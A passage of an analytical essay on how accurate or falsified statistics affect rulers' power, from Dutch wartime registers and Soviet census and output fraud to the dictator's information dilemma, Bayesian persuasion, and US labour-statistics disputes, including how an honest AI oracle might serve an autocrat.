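Tammes went through the correspondence between Lentz and the mayors and found no municipality that had sabotaged the 1941 registration. Seltzer and Anderson think statisticians who helped in such cases acted more from professional zeal and opportunism than from ideology or fear. They place Lentz, Capt and Dedrick in this group, along with a Frenchman whom others remember as a hero.

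René Carmille, an army official and punch-card enthusiast who created the Vichy government's national statistical service, proposed a census that would identify all Jews, as the statistics magazine Significance notes. A popular story, repeated in Marginal Revolution's *Hacking the Nazis* (2017), nonetheless credits him with saving thousands of Jews by setting his machines never to punch column 11 of the census card, which recorded religion. The sympathetic account in La Jaune et la Rouge (2020) holds that the answers to question 11 served only to excuse some young Jews from compulsory youth camps. It describes a quieter form of sabotage, in which Carmille gave oral instructions to stall work on about 110,000 forms from the Vichy office for Jewish affairs. By the time he was arrested three years later, in February 1944, his staff had produced only an unfinished, anonymous table.

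He showed courage in stalling for three years, but it is hard to see how this could have saved thousands of people. He seems to have delayed a statistical count, while the police had their own files of names and had already used them for the Paris round-ups.

The artist Willem Arondéus belonged to a resistance group that made false identity cards. Officials could detect even a perfect forgery by comparing it with the Amsterdam population register, so the group set out to destroy the files. On 27 March 1943 nine members entered the registry building, some dressed as policemen. They sedated the guards, tipped the files onto the floor, soaked them in benzene and set off explosives. Sympathetic firemen arrived late and then used far more water than they needed, according to TracesOfWar's *Raid on the Population Registry of Amsterdam*.

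The fire destroyed only about 15 per cent of the records, because tightly packed cards burn badly. But the archive was out of use for a long time, and officials in contact with the resistance used the confusion to insert false entries, as Anne Frank House's *The Resistance attacks the population register of Amsterdam* describes. An informer's tip led the Germans to the group, and they shot twelve people in early July. The Germans had deported a large part of the city's Jews by the time of the attack on the register.

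In April 1944 British aircraft bombed Lentz's inspectorate in The Hague at the urging of the Dutch underground and destroyed most of the original registration forms. The raid killed 59 employees, including some who had secretly been falsifying documents. According to the Anne Frank House, it became much easier to forge cards and look after people in hiding after the raid. Both attacks are evidence against the view that information adds nothing to the power of those who already have force, though they came late and nobody knows how many lives they saved.

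### Confidentiality rules and their limits

After the war the Dutch authorities removed religion from the census and the population register, and deliberately kept the register decentralised. In 1946 they also told municipalities to send in every card marked "J" so that it could be destroyed. A French law of 1978 banned the computer storage of personal data on racial origins, on political, philosophical or religious opinions, and on union membership.

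Most countries rely on a less drastic rule called statistical confidentiality. A statistics office may use people's answers to produce totals, but it may not release them in a form that identifies anyone. This is a strict case of purpose limitation, a principle that the German constitutional court developed further in its 1983 census judgment. To support the rule, offices strip names from the files, survey a sample instead of everyone, swap some answers between records, or publish figures only for large areas. One survey team stored respondents' answers and identities in separate files and kept the file linking them in another country, beyond the reach of domestic courts. Statisticians have also adopted codes of ethics, including one from the International Statistical Institute in the 1980s and a set of United Nations principles in 1994.

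Seltzer and Anderson observe that the legal rules seem to work well in normal times. But in a crisis a legislature can suspend them, as the American Congress did in both world wars, and an occupying army can ignore them. The rules also focus on identifiable individuals, so they do little about small-area tables. Fordham University noted that in 2004 it emerged that the Census Bureau had given the Department of Homeland Security figures on Arab Americans by zip code.

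Leaving a dangerous question off the form is safer, because no later government can misuse an answer that nobody recorded. Rwanda's registers classified people as Hutu or Tutsi from the 1930s, under Belgian rule, and the organisers of the 1994 genocide used them to plan the killings. But some minority groups in Britain and the United States want more detailed questions, because governments use the answers to correct past discrimination. It is also impossible to be sure which facts will become dangerous, since persecutors have sometimes singled out city dwellers or educated people.

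It may also be possible to infer an omitted fact from the facts that remain. In March 1942 Lentz, on Wimmer's orders, asked the mayors to search every card in their registers for Jews who had not registered. They were to look for membership of a Jewish congregation, names that sounded Jewish, and relatives of known Jews. The work was slow, and Tammes could not establish how many mayors did it. An oracle with access to the same cards could do it quickly, and could still use names and family ties if the cards had never recorded religion.

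## Soviet statistics: what false figures cost a dictatorship

The Dutch register was dangerous because it was accurate. Soviet leaders, by contrast, commanded a large police force and faced no free press or independent courts, but many of the figures they received were wrong because the people who compiled them had good reasons to lie. If accurate information adds to a ruler's power, these false figures should have weakened Soviet leaders to some extent.

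### The census of 1937

In January 1934 Joseph Stalin told a party congress that the Soviet population had reached 168 million. In late 1935 he said it was growing by three million a year. Those figures implied a population of about 177 million by the start of 1937. James von Geldern's *The Lost Census* gives a higher projection of 186.4 million.

The official records of births and deaths implied a population of 170 to 172 million. Even this figure was too high, because officials had left out many deaths from the famine of 1932–33. In 1933 street cleaners in Kiev picked up 9,472 bodies, and on the prosecutor's instructions the city disposed of 5,481 of them without registering the deaths. A 1935 decree, which Stalin probably wrote, nevertheless accused priests and other "class enemies" in the registry offices of recording the same deaths several times.

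After repeated delays, the census took place on 6 January 1937 and counted 162 million people. Ivan Kraval, the head of the statistics office, ordered a full recount of any settlement where somebody might have been missed. His staff checked 25,000 settlements and found only 4,887 more people. Kraval's *Report on the Census* (1937) gave Stalin and the head of government, Molotov, preliminary results on 11 February. They showed that the civilian population had fallen since 1926 by 16 per cent in Kazakhstan and 2 per cent in Ukraine. Stalin had personally added a question on religion, apparently expecting most people to call themselves atheists, but 57 per cent of those who answered said they were believers.

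In March the police arrested four of the senior census specialists. They later arrested Kraval and most heads of the regional statistical centres, and executions followed. Many of the replacements were arrested or executed too, and some managers tried desperately to avoid starting the job. In September the government declared the census invalid.

Officials held a new census in January 1939, without the question on religion. The published total, which Time magazine gave as 170,467,186, matched what Stalin had already told a party congress. Later estimates of how many people officials had invented range from half a million to nearly three million. The next census did not come until 1959.

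Stalin got a roughly honest population count from the 1937 census. He seems to have absorbed it, since in 1939 he dismissed growth of three million a year as a fantasy of the old planners, although he had proclaimed that figure himself. The arrests did more damage to later counts, because a statistician who had seen his predecessors shot for an unwelcome total had a strong reason to produce the one Stalin had announced.

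### Why factories and farms misreported

Soviet planners set quotas for ministries and regions, which divided them among factories and farms. Managers reported how much of their quota they had met, and their pay and careers depended on the report. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010) cites earlier research showing that a factory director who missed the monthly output target by one percentage point lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 per cent of basic salary. Russians used the word *pripiski* for goods that were reported but never produced.

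Harrison used summaries of 59 trials from 1946–47 and 88 party investigations that confirmed a fraud between 1943 and 1962, all from archives that opened after the Soviet collapse. Where the files give a figure, the fraud averaged 25 per cent of the plan in the trials and 22 per cent in the investigations. Detected frauds were probably much larger than typical ones. Former Soviet officials told Western researchers that small deceptions were everywhere and large ones rare.

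On 31 August 1943 a tank factory in the Urals reported that it had fulfilled its August plan, but it did not finish the work until 15 September. On the last day of September it still had to build 44 per cent of that month's tanks. The provincial party secretary, whose own reputation depended on the plan, told the director to catch up quietly. On 2 October the factory reported that it had fulfilled 100.3 per cent of its September plan. Moscow's wartime count therefore included tanks that had not been built, and Moscow awarded the factory third prize in a national competition. The workers knew the prize was undeserved and began to grumble, which is probably how the fraud came out.

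In a more elaborate method, farms sold crops they never delivered and then bought them back. In November 1960 officials in the Ukrainian district of Ovruch gave farms receipts for 2,000 tons of potatoes, to be delivered in spring. The state paid the farms 340 rubles a ton, or 680,000 rubles. By spring there were no potatoes, so the farms "bought back" the missing crop at the retail price of 700 rubles a ton, or 1.4 million rubles. The records showed that the farms had met their quota and the state buyer had made a normal profit, but the farms had lost 720,000 rubles and industrial workers who were expecting potatoes went without.

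The punishments were severe but rare. During a campaign in 1946–47, the courts convicted 242 of 249 defendants over four months. They sentenced four offenders to death in the campaign as a whole. In ordinary times, four out of five party investigations ended in nothing worse than reassignment to another post. Harrison suggests that this leniency arose because experienced managers were hard to replace and because the plan was sometimes impossible to meet. When it was impossible, a lie could suit everyone better than making the dictator admit a mistake.

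Managers also hid how much their factories could produce. If planners learned that a factory had spare workers or machines, they would put them to use, and a factory that beat its quota could expect a higher one the next year. As a result, planners tended to overestimate output and underestimate capacity.

The economist Alec Nove hoped that growth figures might still be accurate despite the false reporting, because he assumed that managers exaggerated by the same proportion every year. Suppose true output rises from 100 to 105. If everyone adds 10 per cent in both years, reported output is 110 and then 115.5, and growth is still 5 per cent. But if the padding rises from 10 to 15 per cent, the second figure is 120.75 and growth appears to be nearly 10 per cent. Harrison found that fraud came in waves, with the largest peak in 1960. He thinks that long-run growth rates are fairly reliable but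 that the figures for particular years may be badly wrong.

### Three years' worth of meat in Ryazan

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted the country to catch up with the United States in meat production. Ryazan, a farming region southeast of Moscow, delivered 48,400 tons of meat in 1958 and had a quota of 51,000 for 1959. At the end of December 1958 its party organisation agreed to aim for 75,000. Three days later one of Khrushchev's trusted officials arrived to ask for 150,000, and the regional party chief, Aleksei Larionov, accepted. On 16 December 1959 the region announced that it had met the target, and the newspapers celebrated on their front pages.

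Investigators later took the total apart, as Gorlizki (2013) recounts in *Scandal in Riazan*:

| What the region counted as meat | Tons |
|---|---|
| Meat it really produced and delivered | about 60,000 |
| Meat and cattle bought elsewhere, even in Moscow shops | 39,500 |
| Cattle left on farms to fatten, some counted twice or invented | 31,200 |
| Sales that existed only on paper | 16,800 |

These add up to 147,500 tons, close to the announced figure, though Gorlizki thinks the last entry is too low. In the paper sales, a farm "delivered" an animal to the state, the state sold it to a village co-operative, and the co-operative sold it back to the farm. The farm could then deliver it again, so ten tons delivered four times counted as 40.

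The campaign left the region's collective farms with almost 350 million rubles of debt and led to the slaughter of hundreds of thousands of cattle. Larionov had promised 200,000 tons for 1960, but only about 60,000 arrived in the first eleven months. He killed himself that September, just before his dismissal. When Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power in 1964, they cited Ryazan against him.

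Officials in Moscow had received many warnings. Averkii Aristov, a senior official there, described them in a speech to the Ryazan party committee in January 1961. Inspectors noticed that a meat plant had issued a very large number of receipts to different farms on one day. They took one receipt to the farm's chairman, who said he had delivered no meat. Whenever such checks seemed likely, Larionov's men travelled to Moscow to stop them. Aristov's office had sent complaints back to the regional committee for investigation, so the accused investigated themselves. About 60 local officials signed a denial of one complaint, and Aristov asked how anyone could have disbelieved so many comrades.

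According to Aristov, Khrushchev had told the region in October 1959 that nobody would condemn it for honestly admitting a shortfall. But officials who admitted one would have been going back on a promise that Khrushchev had praised in public, so their silence isn't surprising. Even the head of the regional secret police asked Larionov for permission to look into the first anonymous letters, and Larionov refused.

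Trust between officials, as well as fear and pressure, helps explain the fraud. Gorlizki compares Ryazan with Kirov, a similar region whose equally domineering leader also wanted to come first in meat production, and finds only modest fraud there. In Ryazan, the districts with the worst fraud were run by men who had worked with Larionov for years and trusted him to protect them. Kirov's officials had weaker ties and were less willing to lie for one another.

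Honest figures might not have made the Soviet people better off. Harrison notes that if Ryazan had cheated less and slaughtered more, consumers would have suffered even more in the end. False reports let people appear to obey a plan that would have ruined them. An honest oracle could have told Khrushchev that the target was impossible, but also which farms still had cattle to seize.

### What better computing could not fix

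In the 1960s the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov designed a national network called OGAS to carry economic data between enterprises and planners. The finance minister opposed it, and in 1970 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, declined to approve the full version. Ministries kept building separate computer systems.

OGAS would have saved planners a lot of time, and Glushkov hoped it would also make their plans more consistent. But it would not have given Larionov a reason to report 60,000 instead of 150,000. False reports would have reached Moscow sooner, although they might also have been easier to compare with others.

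The "socialist calculation debate" concerned a different obstacle. In 1920 the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that without markets for machines and raw materials, planners would have no meaningful prices and so could not tell which use of a ton of steel was worth most. Friedrich Hayek added that much of the relevant knowledge is local, changes constantly, and emerges through people's decisions to buy and sell. In the 1960s Oskar Lange replied that a computer could solve the planners' equations in less than a second. This may have been optimistic, but even a perfect solution depends on the numbers that go into it. An oracle would have the same difficulty if nobody had ever produced the facts it needed. Most modern autocracies have less of this problem because they have markets and can look at prices. They are more likely to lack reliable information about their own officials and about public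 discontent.

### The dictator's information problem

On 21 December 1989 the Romanian ruler Nicolae Ceaușescu addressed a crowd from a balcony in Bucharest. His own party had assembled the crowd, and he was visibly astonished when people jeered. He was dead four days later. In *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) use him to illustrate the economist Ronald Wintrobe's idea that the more people fear a ruler, the less they will say against him, and the less he knows about what they think. Wintrobe (2001) holds that every dictator is necessarily unsure how much support he has.

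Subordinates make the problem worse. Egorov and Sonin (2024) note that dictators, almost as a rule, end up in an "informational vacuum" among loyal but incompetent people. *Why did Putin invade Ukraine?* models how this happens. Repression gives the ruler more to lose if he falls, so he chooses subordinates for loyalty over competence, which makes bad decisions more likely.

Rulers have some remedies for false reporting. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) mentions secret opinion polls and petition systems. Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Sonin argued in 2009 that some dictators tolerate a fairly free press because it tells them which officials are failing. They also argued that rulers with plenty of oil allow less press freedom because their income depends less on competent officials. But citizens read the newspapers too, and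 may discover how many others are unhappy.

Gehlbach and colleagues put the dilemma into a simple model. A ruler is popular with probability p. If he is popular, the public always shows support. If he is unpopular, frightened people still show support with probability q, which rises with repression. After seeing a cheering crowd, he should therefore believe that he is popular with probability

p′ = p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

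If q is 1, everyone cheers regardless, so p′ equals p and the ruler learns nothing. He must then either mobilise the security forces, which is costly but keeps him in power, or gamble that the cheers are real. If he gambles, his opponents may challenge him, but they succeed only if he is unpopular. Mobilising costs less the more repressive the regime is, because the forces are already in place.

### Why an honest oracle might suit an autocrat

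Suppose the ruler in this model secretly acquires an oracle that reveals whether he is popular. Staying in power is worth 1 to him, p is 0.3, and his opponents act only if they think the chance that he is unpopular is above 25 per cent. The table shows what he can expect after a crowd cheers him.

| Regime | q | Belief that he is popular | Cost of mobilising | Value without oracle | Value with oracle |
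|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harsh | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Extreme | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

In the mild regime, the dictator's opponents believe the cheers and leave him alone, so the oracle adds nothing. In the harsh regime, without the oracle he would mobilise every time and lose 0.40. With it he mobilises only when he is unpopular, a gain of 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.14. In the extreme regime, he can mobilise constantly and lose almost nothing, so he hardly needs to know whether he is popular. This fits the earlier argument that information multiplies force but adds little where force is already overwhelming. The figures are invented, and the result would change if his opponents knew about the oracle, because he could then bluff by leaving the troops in their barracks.

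A democratic government already gets much of this information from elections, opposition parties, courts and reporters. An autocrat has weakened those institutions because they could also remove him. An honest oracle would give him some of the information they provide without being independent of him. It would have no career to protect and no family to threaten, so it would lack his officials' reasons to flatter him. Feldstein's *Artificial intelligence and digital repression* similarly lists help with disloyal subordinates among the advantages of AI for autocrats.

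Kraval's census needed a large staff, many of whom could work out that millions of people were missing, and Stalin responded by having the senior ones arrested. A ruler with an oracle could also learn the true figure privately and publish a false one, without losing his statisticians.

So an honest oracle may well strengthen an autocrat's hold on power more than an elected leader's. It is much less clear that the autocrat would govern better with it. A democracy could use the same system in thousands of hospitals, courts and town halls, and its citizens could complain when officials ignored the answers. Some of the autocrat's subjects might benefit too. In the harsh regime above, a ruler who learned that he was popular would not send out the troops, and Khrushchev might have dropped the target if he had learned the truth about the cattle.

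This assumes that the ruler wants honest answers, and the evidence for that is mixed. Stalin set up special agencies to report the truth to him, but he also destroyed his census office. In December 1960 Dmitry Polyansky, one of the country's top leaders, told colleagues that Ryazan had delivered only 60,000 tons. A week later, regional party secretaries across the country received a letter that still credited the region with fulfilling two annual plans, or 102,000 tons. But that lie was meant for other people, and a ruler who tells it may still want the truth in private.

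### False reports and censored data

An honest oracle still depends on its evidence. If every district in Ryazan sends in false figures, the oracle can only report that they seem unreliable. Even that would show the ruler where to send inspectors.

An oracle could often detect large frauds, because they leave traces in other records. Ryazan reported 26,300 tons of meat in the first ten days of October 1959, more than half of its deliveries for all of 1958. In the Ovruch scheme, the farms' accounts showed large losses, and the shops appeared to sell food that city families weren't eating. A liar has to keep all these records consistent, which is why the larger frauds needed so many accomplices. An oracle with access to the farm accounts, herd counts and shop sales would probably have spotted signs of fraud well before Moscow did.

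Censored speech may be harder for AI to use. People who fear punishment avoid saying what they think, so the data for training AI contain less useful information. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "digital dictator's dilemma" in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). Using an AI experiment and a dataset on censorship in China, Yang found that AI became less accurate at censoring as prior censorship and repression increased. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that users keep inventing puns and similar-sounding words to escape detection, while self-censorship leaves fewer examples of dissent for AI to learn from.

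Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI can harm autocracies by reinforcing their ideology. Suppose a ministry trains a system on newspapers that praise a policy. The system predicts that the policy is popular, the ministry extends it, and the newspapers praise it again. In a democracy, people harmed by a biased system can protest and perhaps get it corrected, but the leaders of a dictatorship may never hear about the mistake.

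These problems are serious for the systems governments are likely to build, but they apply less to an oracle that is honest in the sense defined at the start. A censorship program learns to sort posts into permitted and forbidden, whereas an honest oracle would have to consider why people wrote what they did, and would discount praise from people who could go to prison for writing anything else. In the model above, it would know that q was close to 1, which would protect it from false confidence but wouldn't supply the missing opinions.

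An autocrat can use data from abroad to replace some of what he has suppressed at home. Yang and a co-author observe in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from democracies are valuable for repressive AI, and the Carnegie Endowment names posts on X and Facebook as a possible source. Such data would help a system recognise criticism in general, but would not show how many people in a particular province privately agree with it. Yang says in *Authoritarianism could poison AI* that better algorithms, more computing power or more data will not solve the problem.

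### Evidence that bypasses officials

More of the same data might not help, but data that doesn't depend on managers' monthly reports could. Satellites can photograph fields and building sites, meters record how much electricity a factory uses, and banks record who paid whom. In Ryazan the purchases of meat and cattle from elsewhere cost 237 million rubles, and a system that read the farms' payments could have detected that farms were buying the product they were supposed to sell. In Cheliabinsk, another site of fraud in Harrison's files, officials accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished at the end of 1960, although some had no roofs, which a single aerial photograph would have shown.

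People would adapt to the new measurements, as French peasants did when the state taxed their windows. Some Soviet schemes would have left quite convincing payment records, because the money and the butter really changed hands. But a harvest is harder to fake for a satellite than on a form, so better measurement should at least make large frauds rarer. Exposing fraud also requires someone in the capital who wants to look. The investigators who exposed Ryazan had no satellites, and the main change since the previous year was that Moscow had stopped protecting Larionov.

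Loyalty is harder to detect than a missing roof. Records of payments and movements might show that a man gives money to a banned church or visits a dissident, but millions of people dislike a government without doing anything a sensor could record. Many of them don't know what they would do if a protest began. An honest oracle would have to give the ruler a wide range of possibilities, and he might remain nearly as uncertain about what a crowd would do as Ceaușescu should have been.

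An oracle would therefore help the autocrat most in supervising his own officials, and his subjects could lose some freedom as a result. A ruler who tolerates a local newspaper because it exposes men like Larionov risks readers using it to organise against him. If an oracle could expose the same men from bank records and photographs, he could close the newspaper and still detect false reports of meat production.

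## Official statistics: publishing only the answers that suit

Stalin suppressed the 1937 census and later published an inflated total. A government can also release figures selectively without falsifying any, and it can go further by choosing which facts to collect.

### A forged index and a missing one

In January 2007 the Argentine government intervened in INDEC, the country's statistics institute, and sacked several technical staff who had allegedly refused to change how they measured consumer prices. Official inflation for that year was 8.5 per cent. A group of the displaced experts put it at 22 per cent, according to MercoPress' *Argentina's statistics reliability again on the spotlight* (2008). Cision's *Argentina's inflation deception* gives a later official rate of about 10 per cent and a rate of about 25 per cent calculated from online shop prices. Over five years at those rates,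 prices would triple while the official index rose by 61 per cent, and a pension tied to the index would lose nearly half its purchasing power.

Shop prices are public, so outsiders could check the index. *Online and Official Price Indexes* (Cavallo, 2013) used prices that large supermarkets in five Latin American countries posted online between October 2007 and March 2011. In Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, these prices roughly tracked official inflation, which suggests that the method works. In Argentina, they implied an inflation rate nearly three times the official one. The official index had lacked credibility since January 2007, and when INDEC suspended it in December 2015, the country had no official measure of inflation (Cavallo and Bertolotto, 2016, *Serie completa de inflación de Argentina de 1943 a 2016*).

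In June 2023 the unemployment rate among urban Chinese aged 16 to 24 reached 21.3 per cent, the third monthly record in a row. On 15 August, when the July figure was due, China's National Bureau of Statistics suspended the series. Gordon (2023) reported that the bureau wanted to study, among other things, whether students looking for work before they graduate should count as unemployed. *NBS suspends release of youth unemployment rate* (Cheng, 2023) quotes the bureau's general explanation that its labour survey needed "further enhancement and optimization". According to DW's *China stops publishing youth unemployment data amid slump* (2023), the bureau published an overall unemployment rate of 5.3 per cent the same day, and its spokesman called employment "generally stable".

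The question about students was fair, but the bureau could have kept publishing the old series while it looked for an answer. It resumed publishing the figure in January 2024, with students excluded. Unlike Argentina's government, the bureau had not published a number that outsiders could refute with a list of supermarket prices. An outsider would have had to survey thousands of young people to replace the missing figure.

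### How an honest test can double public support

Choosing what to investigate is a subtler method than dropping a series. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how far someone could steer a perfectly rational audience this way while reporting every result truthfully. Its example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict, but the same numbers apply to a government that wants support for a policy.

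Suppose the public thinks a policy is good with probability 0.3 and will support it if that probability reaches 0.5. The government wants support either way. It commits to a test that returns "yes" whenever the policy is good and 3/7 of the time when it is bad. In 100 such cases, the results would on average be:

| Result | Policy good | Policy bad | Total | Belief after the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
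| Yes | 30 | 30 | 60 | 0.5 |
| No | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The public therefore supports the policy 60 per cent of the time, although it knows that only 30 per cent of such policies are good and that the government designed the test to win its support. It would never support the policy without a test, and would support it 30 per cent of the time if the test always correctly identified good and bad policies.

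Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, requires only that the beliefs after the test average out to the belief before it. Here they do, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The government can't raise the average, but it can choose how to spread it. It makes each "no" as damning as possible, because the public was going to oppose the policy anyway, and each "yes" only just convincing enough. If the starting belief is p and the public needs a higher belief t, the best test passes bad policies with probability

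f = p(1 − t) / (t(1 − p))

and wins support with probability p/t. With p = 0.3 and t = 0.5, these come to 3/7 and 0.6.

The public gains nothing from this test. Without it, the public would oppose all 100 policies and be right about 70. With it, the public rejects 40 bad policies, supports 30 good ones and wrongly supports 30 bad ones, so it is still right about 70. A fully informative test would make it right about all 100.

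Instead of using a randomised test, a government with an oracle could look for a question whose true answer is yes for every good policy and for about three in seven bad ones. For the dam in the earlier example, it might ask whether the flood risk will fall in most of the nine districts. The answer would be yes for a good dam, but also for some bad dams that lower the risk in seven districts and flood the other two. Even if the oracle answers accurately and the ministry publishes both the question and the answer, residents who understand exactly what has happened may still find that supporting the dam is their best choice.

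### Why the controller needs a trusted messenger

The model depends on commitment, meaning the government can't distort or hide the result once it is in. If it could report "yes" whatever happened, a "yes" would carry no information. Belief would stay at 0.3 and nobody would support the policy. Kamenica and Gentzkow therefore look for real settings that constrain the sender. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Researchers who want to publish a clinical trial in a major medical journal must register its design before they enrol any patients. The model's conclusion also holds if the sender can conceal findings, provided the audience knows which test the sender chose and can verify whatever the sender reports.

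A trusted oracle could supply this commitment. If people can see the question and receive the answer directly from the system, they have no reason to suspect that an official altered it. A ministry's own economists could run the same slanted test, but many people would doubt a "yes" from them. The oracle's honesty would therefore help a controller persuade people, even if everyone knew the controller's motives.

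Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, study what happens when people trust the messenger only partly. In their model, an office reports the true result of the announced test with probability χ, and otherwise reports whatever its political masters want. For the policy above, suppose the government announces a perfectly accurate test. After a "yes", the public should believe the policy is good with probability

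0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − χ))

This equals 0.5 when χ is 4/7. Above that level, the government can make up for some distrust by announcing a stricter test, and still win support 60 per cent of the time. Just below it, even a perfect test persuades nobody, so the government never wins support.

Some distrust can also help the public. In one of the paper's examples, a leader uses a central bank's report to encourage a firm to invest. When the bank is fully credible, the leader commissions a vague report, and the firm profits no more than it would without one. When the bank's credibility, χ, falls to two-thirds, the leader has to commission a fully revealing report to be believed, and the firm's expected profit rises from 1/4 to 1/3. In the policy example, distrust doesn't help the public, which is still right in only 70 cases out of 100.

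On this account, a government that understood its own interests would protect its statisticians' reputation and slant the questions they are asked instead of their answers. Argentina's government forged its price index and lost the public's trust in it, so the figures were of little use for persuading people.

### When silence gives the answer away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that selective release should fail. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) considers a salesman who may hide facts about a product but may not misstate them. A sensible buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is bad, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

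Suppose youth unemployment is 15, 18, 21 or 24 per cent, and the public thinks each equally likely. If the government never published the figure, people would guess the average, 19.5. A government with a figure of 15 or 18 would therefore publish it. Silence would then mean 21 or 24, and people would guess 22.5, so a government with a figure of 21 would publish too. Only a government with a figure of 24 would have nothing to gain by publishing, so people would infer 24 from its silence.

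In August 2023, China suspended publication of its youth unemployment rate. The next day, Trivium China's *Summertime sadness…suspended* (2023) said the rate had probably hit another record in July, since new graduates were entering the job market. The suspension hid the size of the change, but informed readers could guess that the rate had risen.

Milgrom's argument assumes that disclosure costs nothing and that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. The Chinese series met the second condition because the bureau had published it every month. Questions to an oracle often wouldn't. Suppose people think a dam is a good idea with probability 0.6 and will support it as long as that stays at 0.5 or above. They also think there is a probability a that the minister has asked an oracle whether it is. The minister would publish a good answer and hide a bad one. After hearing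 nothing, people should believe that the dam is a good idea with probability

0.6(1 − a) / (1 − 0.6a)

If they are certain that the minister asked, this is zero. If a is 0.2, it is about 0.55 and they keep supporting the dam. A minister who has privately received a bad answer can keep public support by staying quiet, as long as people think the probability that the minister asked (a) is below 1/3.

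Gaps in published statistics that have innocent explanations also make it harder to infer anything from later gaps. The United States published no unemployment rate for October 2025 because a 43-day government shutdown had stopped officials from collecting the data. Real reasons for secrecy, such as the danger of publishing some technical discoveries, also give cover to a controller who withholds an answer only because it is embarrassing.

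People may also be too trusting of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes an experiment in which players with private information could disclose it or keep quiet. They disclosed good news and withheld bad news, as the theory predicts. But many recipients were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback about what it had concealed. Readers of a monthly series get some practice at this, unlike people who hear about a single answer on one dam.

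### The American rules since August 2025

In 1971 the Nixon administration drew wide criticism for how it characterised new unemployment figures. The Office of Management and Budget, part of the President's executive office, later issued rules on releasing major economic statistics. The current version dates from 1985 and covers 36 statistics, according to Brookings' *Principal Federal Economic Indicators (PFEIs)*. Agencies must publish a calendar of release dates for the year ahead. They must normally release monthly and quarterly figures within 22 working days of the end of the period, and announce changes of method for these series at least three reports in advance.

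On 1 August 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that the economy had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its earlier counts for May and June by a combined 258,000, according to NTD's *Trump Names Economist Brett Matsumoto to Head Bureau of Labor Statistics*. The bureau routinely revises its counts because some employers reply late, but these revisions were unusually large. President Trump called the numbers "RIGGED" and dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day.

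*The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration has never presented any evidence of manipulation. The paper compares a newspaper-based index of economic policy uncertainty for the week before the dismissal and the week after. The rise implied about $20 billion in lost output, compared with an annual BLS budget of $704 million. The estimate is rough because the bad jobs report came out on the day of the dismissal and may itself have caused some of the uncertainty.

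Trump first chose E. J. Antoni, a conservative critic of the bureau, to replace McEntarfer, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. A long-serving deputy ran the bureau until the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, one of its own economists, by 51 votes to 47 on 7 August 2026. He took office four days later, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Brett Matsumoto, Commissioner*. Hours before the vote, the bureau had published its largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's dismissal, Mutikani (2026) reported. The bureau continued to publish bad news under Matsumoto. On 4 December it announced that employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, and it lowered its job figures for the two previous months by a total of 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*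 (2026).

So the dismissal doesn't seem to have given the President more flattering figures. The contrast with Argentina is encouraging, but sixteen months is a short time, and the threat of dismissal can influence methodological decisions that outsiders rarely notice.

### What the safeguards can do

**Fixed release calendars** make it obvious when a figure is missing. If everyone knows that a figure is due at 8.30 on Friday, people will expect an explanation if it doesn't appear, and they can reason as Milgrom's buyer does. The requirement to announce changes of method in advance would also make a sudden suspension like China's harder to pass off as routine maintenance. But the Office of Management and Budget, which is the White House's budget office, polices these rules, and its *Statistical Policy Directive on Compilation, Release, and Evaluation* (1985) lets one of its own administrators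 grant exceptions. A calendar also covers only the series that somebody has decided to produce. In 2025 the BLS stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes for lack of resources. Nobody has shown a political motive, but a government could deliberately achieve the same result by cutting a budget.

**Independent offices** protect figures if the people who compile them can refuse an order and keep their jobs. Legal autonomy alone doesn't ensure this, since INDEC had it when the Argentine government sacked its staff. At the BLS the commissioner is the only political appointee, which may explain why removing McEntarfer changed so little. Lawder and Burns reported that Matsumoto told senators career staff should make the decisions about keeping the agency apolitical. But the protection is getting weaker. Mutikani reports that more than a third of senior posts were vacant at the start of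 2026, and that the administration wants to strip job protections from an estimated 50,000 federal employees. Erica Groshen, a former commissioner who worked on the $20 billion estimate, fears that statisticians will be among them.

Independence also works better when outsiders can produce a rival figure, as Cavallo did with supermarket prices. If only one organisation had a very capable oracle, others might be unable to check whether its published answers were representative.

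**Limits on early access** stop officials from trading on a figure or presenting it in their own way before anyone else sees it. The President receives the data in advance. Other officials outside the agency may see the data under embargo at most 30 minutes before release. The 1985 rules barred executive branch employees from commenting until an hour after release, and in 2024 the Office of Management and Budget cut this wait to 30 minutes.

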